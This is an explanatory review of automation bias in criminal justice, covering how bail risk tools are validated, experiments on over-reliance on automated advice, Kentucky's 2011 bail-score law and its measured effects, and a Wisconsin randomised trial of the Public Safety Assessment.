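# Automation bias in justice: validated tools and the officials who act on their outputs

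## What validation measures and what it leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight, by acting on it when it is wrong or by failing to look for or heed evidence against it. Psychologists documented it among pilots in the 1990s. It matters in criminal justice because courts, police forces and forensic laboratories now use software to score the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, to estimate the danger to a victim of domestic violence, or to search a database for a matching fingerprint or face. A person nearly always makes the final decision. Faults in such software therefore affect legal decisions mostly through the people who rely on it, as Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025) point out in *AI bias*.

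In a bail case, for example, court records supply data on a defendant, such as age, current charge and past convictions. A tool turns the data into an output, usually a score or a category such as "high risk". A judge reads the output, hears the lawyers, and releases or jails the defendant. A released defendant may miss court or commit a new offence, while a jailed defendant waits for trial in a cell.

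Validation measures how well a tool's outputs match the truth or a later outcome. Researchers run past cases through the tool and count how often the output fits what happened. They do not test how a person reads the output and decides what to do. A tool can therefore do well in validation even if the officials who use it ignore every score or follow all the wrong ones.

### Three separate questions

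In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in bail, sentencing and parole, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. An answer to one does not settle the next. A tool may predict fairly well but no better than judges, or it may beat judges in a direct comparison but leave their decisions unchanged because they disregard it.

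In one framework for comparing tools with judges, *Y* is the outcome and *X* is the recorded facts about a defendant. The tool predicts *Y* from *X* alone. A judge also sees things missing from the records, labeled *U*, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and is influenced by noise, such as fatigue or the defendant's manner in court. Measuring the tool's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with *Y*. Testing whether it predicts better than a judge requires comparing its errors with the judge's. Measuring its effect on decisions requires comparing what judges decide with the tool and without it. Those decisions may also reflect aims unrelated to prediction, such as retribution or deterrence.

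Dyevre and Shahvaroughi liken the three questions to the phases of a drug trial, an analogy they take from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Validation corresponds to the earliest phases, in which a drug must show basic safety. Comparison with human judgment corresponds to phase 2, in which researchers compare the drug with a placebo or current best practice. A study of officials using the tool corresponds to phase 3, the only phase that shows the effect on the outcomes that matter. On this analogy, a court that adopts a tool based on a validation study has stopped after phase 1.

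The study by Kleinberg and colleagues belongs to the second phase. They trained a machine learning model on bail cases and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the risk range instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulation, releasing defendants by the model's ranking cut either crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Those are large gains, but the simulation assumes that the model's recommendations take effect directly, which no bail court allows. Other comparisons are less favourable to the machine, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence on the second question mixed in both laboratory and court data.

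### Measures of accuracy

A tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a person who does not warrant one, and a false negative is a failure to flag a person who does. An overall accuracy rate combines the two, so it can hide how often each occurs. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but misses every reoffender.

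Most tools produce a probability or a score, and somebody has to decide where "high risk" begins, such as at a 20% or 35% chance of reoffending, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crime. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The decision therefore depends on how many harmless people a society is willing to jail to prevent one offence, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat it as a normative choice that cannot be settled with data.

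Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a tool scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks such a pair correctly seven times in ten. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Published figures for US bail tools run from 0.64 to 0.73. Because the AUC does not measure performance at any particular threshold, two tools with the same AUC can produce quite different numbers of false alarms at the threshold a court has chosen.

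The AUC also depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, can reveal whether the probabilities are too high or too low. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in ten released people with a predicted risk of 10% will go on to reoffend. A judge who reads a percentage on a form needs calibration at least as much as good ranking. Yet very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

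Error rates can also differ between groups. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts, became notorious after studies found that its false positive rate was twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Its critics compared error rates, whereas validation researchers more often check whether people with the same prediction reoffend at the same rate in each group. When the groups' underlying reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can meet both standards, so a finding that a tool is "fair" means little unless the reader knows which standard the researchers applied.

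Validators usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, but many crimes go unreported, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers patrol an area. Missed court dates can be measured more reliably because the court records them directly.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Bail tools are also difficult to validate, whichever measure is used, because researchers can learn whether a defendant returned to court only if a judge released that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes detention as a form of censoring, because past bail decisions hide the outcomes that the tools are meant to predict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case.

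The outcome rate of released defendants is an unreliable estimate for jailed defendants with the same record if judges acted on something outside the record. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and history, but one threatens a witness in the corridor. The judge jails him and releases the other, who stays out of trouble. Applying the released man's outcome to both assumes that the jailed man would have behaved just as well. Evaluators who ignore such private information end up with inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

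Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved the problem of missing outcomes for jailed defendants. Cases in their data were assigned to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use outcomes for defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to simulate outcomes under a range of assumptions.

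*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges see more than the recorded data, a tool's performance is only partially identified, meaning that the data confine it to a range. A single figure requires assuming that, given the recorded facts, release is unrelated to the outcome and that every kind of defendant had a real chance of release. Neither assumption is safe in a courtroom. An accuracy figure based only on released defendants describes the tool's performance among people whom judges had already thought fit to release.

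### Automation bias in the cockpit and after

The first research on how people act on automated advice studied pilots, not judges. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, even though other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Mosier's group later defined automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

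The definition covers two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output despite available information that contradicts it, as when a detective arrests a man on a mistaken face match although the file contains proof that he was elsewhere. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when an officer sends a woman home without protection because her score is low, although her statement describes a death threat.

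Some of the clearest measurements come from *Automation*, the final report on a project for NASA by Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier. In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and participants who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average.

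The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The aid alerted them correctly 94% of the time, but they put the figure at about 81%. People can therefore fail to check a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy.

Automation bias also appears outside aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, which is a reason for caution in applying any single figure to a court.

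### Complacency and anchoring

Automation bias is often confused with complacency, which is a problem of monitoring rather than of the decision that follows. People who supervise an automated system detect fewer of its malfunctions than people who do the job by hand. The two problems overlap considerably, since a person who has stopped watching will also miss the evidence against an output, but a complacent supervisor may never face a wrong output.

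Anchoring occurs when an early piece of information, from any source, pulls a later estimate towards it, whether or not the information is relevant. A prosecutor's sentencing demand can anchor a judge, just as a computer's score can. Researchers measure anchoring by the weight of advice, which is the shift from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. If a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that the judge adopted it fully. Anchoring is therefore a matter of degree, and some movement towards good advice is sensible.

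*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias and anchoring in the same group of experts. Twenty-eight people trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. A case counted as automation bias only if the expert dropped a correct first answer to follow wrong AI advice. This happened in 7% of cases, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review had found across medicine. Anchoring was more general, and the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Under time pressure, automation bias was no more frequent, but the errors it produced were larger. Here too, accuracy improved overall with the AI's help.

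### Weak and strong forms

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a system's output without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the output anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, an unwarranted transfer of trust from one's own judgment to the system.

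Skitka had looked for this difference in a separate study. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. Across 18 such choices, the students did not favor the computer on average, but went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than read them and discounted what they saw. This suggests that the weak form is the usual one, at least when the contrary evidence is as plain as a number on a page.

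Jovchevski and colleagues rely on the pathology experiment as evidence for the strong form. The experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, which improved the estimate in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. A sceptic can reply that it is rational for an expert who feels unsure, and has seen the system do well, to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has had little data on applicants with irregular incomes, but still defers to it over their own sound judgment about one of them.

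The answer works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason for doubt, but less well for the pathologists. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad in advance may follow a reasonable policy and still make some harmful changes. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024 provides better evidence because it had a control group. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. A game among strangers is quite different from a bail hearing, but the result shows people acting on a machine's advice against their own stated assessment.

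Both forms of automation bias require contrary evidence that the person could realistically have used. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore exclude cases in which design or workload makes that evidence impractical to use. On their account, a magistrate with a score, a thick file and four minutes per case may not be biased, however often the score is misleading; the fault lies with whoever set the timetable. They also exclude cases in which officials follow a tool to protect themselves. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many thought tools like COMPAS were not particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because a score reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. An observer who saw only the decisions could not tell such a judge from one who trusted the tool too much.

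### Algorithm aversion

People can also rely on an algorithm too little, resisting it even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. This is called algorithm aversion. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarises the best-known finding, by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when the human alternative is worse. Logg and colleagues found the reverse in 2019 in numerical estimation tasks, where people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to identical advice from a person. Which tendency is stronger depends on the context. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the field concerned, which would include judges.

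A judge who dismisses a sound risk score may release a dangerous person or jail a harmless one, the same harms that automation bias can cause. But Poama and Fosch-Villaronga note that scepticism is justified when officials have evidence that a tool performs poorly, and the usual AUC of bail tools leaves plenty of room for justified doubt.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They conclude that introducing the scores has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, but the studies they draw on cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. Part of their evidence is that judges often override the tools, meaning they decide against the output. In Spain, by contrast, police accept the output of a risk system for domestic violence in about 95% of cases. It is not safe to infer independence from frequent overrides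 or automation bias from rare ones, as some arithmetic shows.

### Two officials with the same acceptance rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 are truly high risk. A tool catches 70 of the 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. Its 210 errors consist of 30 misses and 180 false alarms. It correctly clears 80% of the people who are not high risk, but only 70 of its 250 flags are right because high-risk cases are rare.

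Two officials each use this tool in 1,000 cases and override it in 100, so both have an acceptance rate (the share of decisions that agree with the tool's output) of 90%. The first official overrides at random. On average, that reverses 7 of the 70 correct flags and turns 3 of the 30 misses into flags, so 66 people are caught. It also cancels 18 of the 180 false alarms but creates 72 new ones among the 720 people the tool had rightly cleared, for a total of 234. The second official overrides only when the tool is wrong, correcting 20 misses and 80 false alarms, so 90 people are caught and 100 false alarms remain.

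| | High-risk people caught | High-risk people missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 70 | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| First official | 66 | 34 | 234 | 268 |
| Second official | 90 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The tool would get the same validation results for both officials, and an audit would show that they accept its outputs at the same rate. Yet their joint performance, meaning the accuracy of the decisions each official makes with the tool, is very different. The first official's decisions are less accurate than those of a clerk who accepted every output.

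Final errors equal the tool's errors, minus correct overrides, plus wrong ones. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, overriding helps when more than half of the overrides are correct. Random overrides of this tool are correct only 21% of the time, because the tool errs in 21% of cases. The tool alone makes 210 errors, and with 100 overrides the final number can be between 110 and 310. A 95% acceptance rate means 50 overrides, which narrows the range to between 160 and 260. The result can still be far better or far worse than the tool's own.

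The acceptance rate also does not show how much an official relied on the tool, because the official might have reached the same decision without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own decision. Suppose two officials each override the tool in 100 of the 1,000 cases, so that both have an acceptance rate of 90%. The first would have agreed with the tool unaided in 880 cases, and all 100 overrides are among the other 120. This official followed the tool in 20 of 120 disagreements, a reliance of 17%. The second would have agreed unaided in only 500 cases and made all 100 overrides among the other 500, following the tool in 400 of 500 disagreements, a reliance of 80%.

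Even a reliance of 80% may be right if the tool is correct more often than the official when the two disagree. Guo and colleagues compare the official with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same two recommendations and the same case. They divide the official's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the two officials in the table had formed identical judgments before seeing the output, their reliance would also be equal, and the whole gap between 268 and 110 errors would be a difference in discrimination loss.

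A high acceptance rate alone does not prove automation bias. Researchers also need to know what the official would have decided without the output and what the right decision was. They can learn the first by recording a decision before they reveal the output, as Rosbach and colleagues did, or by randomly assigning comparable cases to officials with and without the tool. With a before-and-after record, they can sort each disagreement between official and tool into one of the four classes set out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). An official who was right and switches to wrong advice has over-relied on the tool, while one who was wrong and rejects correct advice has relied too much on personal judgment. In the other two classes, the official correctly rejects wrong advice or accepts correct advice. The right decision is harder to establish because the selective labels problem also applies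 here. Researchers need test cases with known answers or a design that accounts for the missing outcomes.

The key comparison is between officials' decisions with and without the tool's output in the 210 cases where the tool is wrong. If officials decide 120 of these correctly without the output and only 40 with it, the output has caused 80 more errors. Those errors are automation bias where the file held usable evidence against the output. Evaluators should make the same comparison for the 790 cases where the tool is right, because officials may gain more correct decisions there than they lose on the 210, as the students in Skitka's experiment did with an unreliable aid.

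## Kentucky's mandatory bail scores

In June 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 began requiring judges to consider a risk score whenever they set bail. It recommended that they release defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail, but let them do otherwise if they gave a reason. Court staff had already calculated such scores for years, so the law changed only how judges were to use them. That makes Kentucky one of the few places where researchers can separate judges' response to a recommendation from their response to a prediction.

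### Bail by telephone

Kentucky judges usually set bail over the telephone, a procedure Albright (2025) describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. After police book a defendant into jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant and calculates a risk score. Within 24 hours the officer phones a judge, who decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, listened to eight sample calls. In each, the officer gave the defendant's name and age, the charges, the risk assessment and an account of the incident from the police report.

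The judge's main choice is whether to require money bail, a sum that the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. Albright calls release without such a payment "lenient bail". Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who lacks the money cannot pay a bondsman to post it. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set and spent the next 83 days in jail.

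House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the state's incarcerated population. Until then, officers could leave the risk level out of the call. The law required them to include it and recommended lenient bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges had to give a reason to override the recommendation, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. Defendants can be labeled flight risks on slight grounds. The Intercept (2020) reports that the authorities regarded Demontez Campbell as a flight risk after an arrest at his own house in Hardin County because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away.

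### From points to risk levels

The tool then in use, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. The state's pretrial agency built it from its own court records, using a regression to predict whether a released defendant would miss court or be rearrested. From March 2011 the points were as follows.

| Finding about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
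| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or less than a year in the area | 2 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or a past failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Past failure to appear on a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
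| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the level but not the total. A defendant with a pending case, a past misdemeanour conviction, a drug history and one missed court date on a misdemeanour would have 13 points and, after June 2011, a recommendation for lenient bail. If the same defendant had no verified means of support, the total would be 14, and the judge would hear "high risk" with no recommendation.

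The legislature set the cutoff for lenient bail at 14 points, and 90% of cases fell below it. Before the law, judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. House Bill 463 therefore instructed judges, through a risk tool, to be more lenient.

### How judges responded

The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the recommendation every time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's (2018) policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia.

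The brief draws on Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the reform, which covers more than a million criminal cases. Stevenson found that the law considerably changed the bail that judges set but only slightly increased releases. One reason this can happen is that some defendants can afford money bail, so releasing them without it changes their bail terms but not the number of people in jail. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

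The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. *Disparate Justice*, a later report by the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy on differences between counties, reported money bail in nearly 60% of cases. In the weeks before the law, about two-thirds of the cases in Albright's data had ended without lenient bail. The two figures come from different samples, but they are close, even though the state had recommended lenient bail in nine out of ten cases.

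Stevenson also found that the response varied across the state. A statewide average therefore combines courts where the law made a real difference with courts where it made little.

Kentucky later tried releasing people arrested for low-level offences automatically, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that total hours in detention fell by 43%, missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests hardly changed. The programme covered less serious cases than House Bill 463, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest how much a reform's effect can depend on whether a judge has to agree to it.

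### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright sought to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. Most places introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced the score first, and when it later added the recommendation, only some defendants received one.

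Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, while the scoring rules stayed the same. House Bill 463 also required the police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright dropped those offences so that a change in who was arrested would not look like a change in judges' behaviour.

The simplest comparison is between low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, and high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half from a starting point of 31%. If judges had become more lenient in general that summer, both groups would have benefited.

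Even after the law raised lenient decisions from 31 to about 46 in every 100 low- and moderate-risk cases, judges overrode the recommendation in the other 54 and required money. Their acceptance rate was thus about 46%, but they would have granted lenient bail in 31 of those 46 cases without the recommendation. Their reliance on it was about 22%, since they followed it in 15 of the 69 cases in which they would otherwise have required money.

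The 15-point figure covers everyone from first-time offenders to people just short of high risk. For a closer comparison, Albright looked at defendants who scored 13 or 14, just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common for those just below it. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off more often had a past felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

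Some officers had not mentioned risk levels before the law required it, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
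| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At the lower cut-off, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it (7.9 divided by 9.9), which implies that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The old gap of 6.5 points contained 0.8 × *L* plus whatever the felony convictions contributed, so *L* is at most 8.1. The other 20% of cases, in which judges began to use the level only after the law, account for 0.2 × *L* of the 6.2 points. The effect of the recommendation is therefore 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*, or between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Among defendants with 14 points, 16% received lenient bail. Relative to that rate, the recommendation raised lenient bail by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

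This range is less certain than it looks because it depends on treating each estimated gap as exact, although the figures from before the law come from less than three months of cases. It also depends on the assumption that judges had used the levels equally often at both cut-offs.

As a separate check that does not depend on the algebra, Albright examined misdemeanour cases in which the defendant scored zero, about 7% of the total. A judge who already knows that the charge is minor and the defendant has no record learns nothing from the label "low risk". Yet the share of these cases given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%, so the recommendation evidently influenced judges even when the score gave them no new information.

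Reported figures for this study vary. Albright's March 2024 draft reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, and McKay's January 2025 article repeats that number. An intermediate version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gave 40%. The April 2025 version gives 30 to 40%, as does Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website.

### Cover for the judge, or misplaced trust?

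Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. People can see a judge's mistake when a defendant released without bail commits a crime, but nobody can observe the mistake of keeping a harmless defendant in jail. When the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame for a bad outcome.

In Albright's model, the judge chooses the type of bail with the lower expected harm to the judge. For money bail, this is the chance that it leads to detention multiplied by the damage detention does to the judge's reputation. For lenient bail, it is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame for it. Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of leading to detention, with reputational damage of 1, and the defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, with blame of 8. The expected harm is 0.5 for money bail and 0.8 for lenient bail, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation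 halves the blame to 4, the expected harm from lenient bail falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses it, even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

The rival explanation is that judges trusted the recommendation too much and came to believe that defendants were safer than they were. Albright tests a version of this explanation in which a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction. If that were true, judges who already knew the risk level would have had no reason to change their decisions, but they did change them.

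That result does not fully rule out misplaced trust. "Moderate risk" ranks a defendant above some people and below others without giving a probability. A judge who had taken it to mean a 30% chance of misconduct might infer from the legislature's recommendation of release that the true figure was lower, in which case the recommendation would have changed the judge's estimate. This is less plausible for people with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, because judges already knew they were low risk, yet their treatment changed too. The evidence therefore favours blame over misplaced trust as the explanation, most clearly at the bottom of the scale.

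Elections provide a further test because they make visible mistakes riskier for judges without making a tool more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Fear of blame would better explain this pattern than trust in the algorithm, which has little reason to change with the electoral calendar. However, that fear might make judges harsher towards high-risk defendants even without an algorithm's recommendation.

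Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit his risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that a recommendation can also increase the blame on an official who departs from it.

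Motives other than fear of blame or trust in the score would produce the same pattern in Kentucky. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. Albright therefore claims only that the results are "consistent with" a change in the consequences judges face for mistakes.

Judges who defer to the tool to avoid blame are not showing automation bias, since they may have judged the evidence well. Teaching them about the tool's error rate would probably change little, because the recommendation offers the same protection from blame whether the tool is good or bad. This kind of deference need not be harmful. If fear of blame had made Kentucky's judges too strict, the recommendation may have corrected that. Finding out would require knowing which decisions changed and how those defendants behaved.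 Researchers have since pursued this question by studying the quality of judges' overrides.

### Equal scores, different bail

In the March 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation made courts treat similar black and white defendants less alike, the opposite of what supporters of risk tools hope for. Before the law took effect, black and white defendants with low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants in this range were 10 points more likely to receive it. Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. The difference persisted among defendants with identical scores.

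The tool accounted for only part of the overall gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average, 6.4 against 5.3, so they would have received lenient bail less often even if every judge had followed the recommendation. That gap would have been 3.3 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 9.3.

Most of the racial difference arose because judges in counties with more black defendants changed their decisions less. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are black, while in a handful the share exceeds 30%. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Individual judges mostly did not apply the recommendation differently by race, but black defendants still lost its benefit in counties where judges ignored it. Stevenson similarly found that the law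 had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for differing regional trends.

Albright suggested that judges in racially mixed counties may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover, but did not test this directly. The April 2025 version leaves out the analysis by race, so the finding of unequal effects at equal scores rests on the earlier draft.

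## A randomised trial of a bail score in Wisconsin

Kentucky's law applied to every judge from the same day, so researchers had to estimate what judges would have done without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed a more direct comparison. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave a risk score to the official setting bail in about half of cases and withheld it in the rest. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county.

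### The Public Safety Assessment

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers completed in 2013 with money from the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. Over 40 US jurisdictions have adopted it, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. It has nine inputs: the defendant's age; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending; past misdemeanour convictions; past felony convictions; past violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; missed court dates before that; and any past sentence to jail or prison. Race and gender are not inputs. Staff can find everything in official records, so the tool, unlike Kentucky's checklist, needs no interview. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers appear to have derived the points from a logistic regression, a standard model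 for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to make scoring easier.

The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent offence. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation with its own "decision-making framework", a fixed formula that combines them with local law, policy and resources. Dane County's formula had four levels, one for a signature bond and three for cash bail with increasingly strict terms.

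A defendant given a signature bond pays nothing in advance but may owe a set sum after missing court. The county rarely collected the money, so in practice the defendant was released on a promise to return. Cash bail works like Kentucky's money bail, and Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen either.

Such tools have been moderately accurate in validation studies. A 2021 review by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, reported AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six bail tools, including COMPAS and the one tested in Wisconsin. The AUCs for sentencing tools are similar, ranging from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

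A range drawn from many places does not show how a tool performs in a particular county, so researchers also test it locally, as Zottola, Desmarais and Chen did in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (2025). The tool seems to have done poorly in Dane County. According to the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores.

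### How the trial worked

Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, holds first hearings in a courtroom attached to the jail. Court commissioners preside, though the published studies mostly call them judges. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the trial's interim report, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe afternoons with 20 to 40 defendants and hearings of three to seven minutes each. A prosecutor and a public defender both attended and could argue about bail, unlike in Kentucky's telephone calls.

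Court employees calculated the score for every eligible case. If the case number was even, they gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal record they were based on. If the number was odd, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so nobody could choose a case's group. The trial randomised cases rather than people, so a defendant arrested twice could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. In both groups the commissioner read the charges and a sworn police account of the incident, listened to the lawyers, and could look up the defendant's record on a computer.

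The detailed statistical analyses use cases from the trial's first 12 months, each followed for 12 months. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) kept only the first hearing for each person, which left 1,891 cases, 948 with the score and 943 without. They measured missed court dates, new offences and new violent offences while the case was pending. About 30% of defendants missed a court date, 28% had a new offence on record and 6% had a new violent offence.

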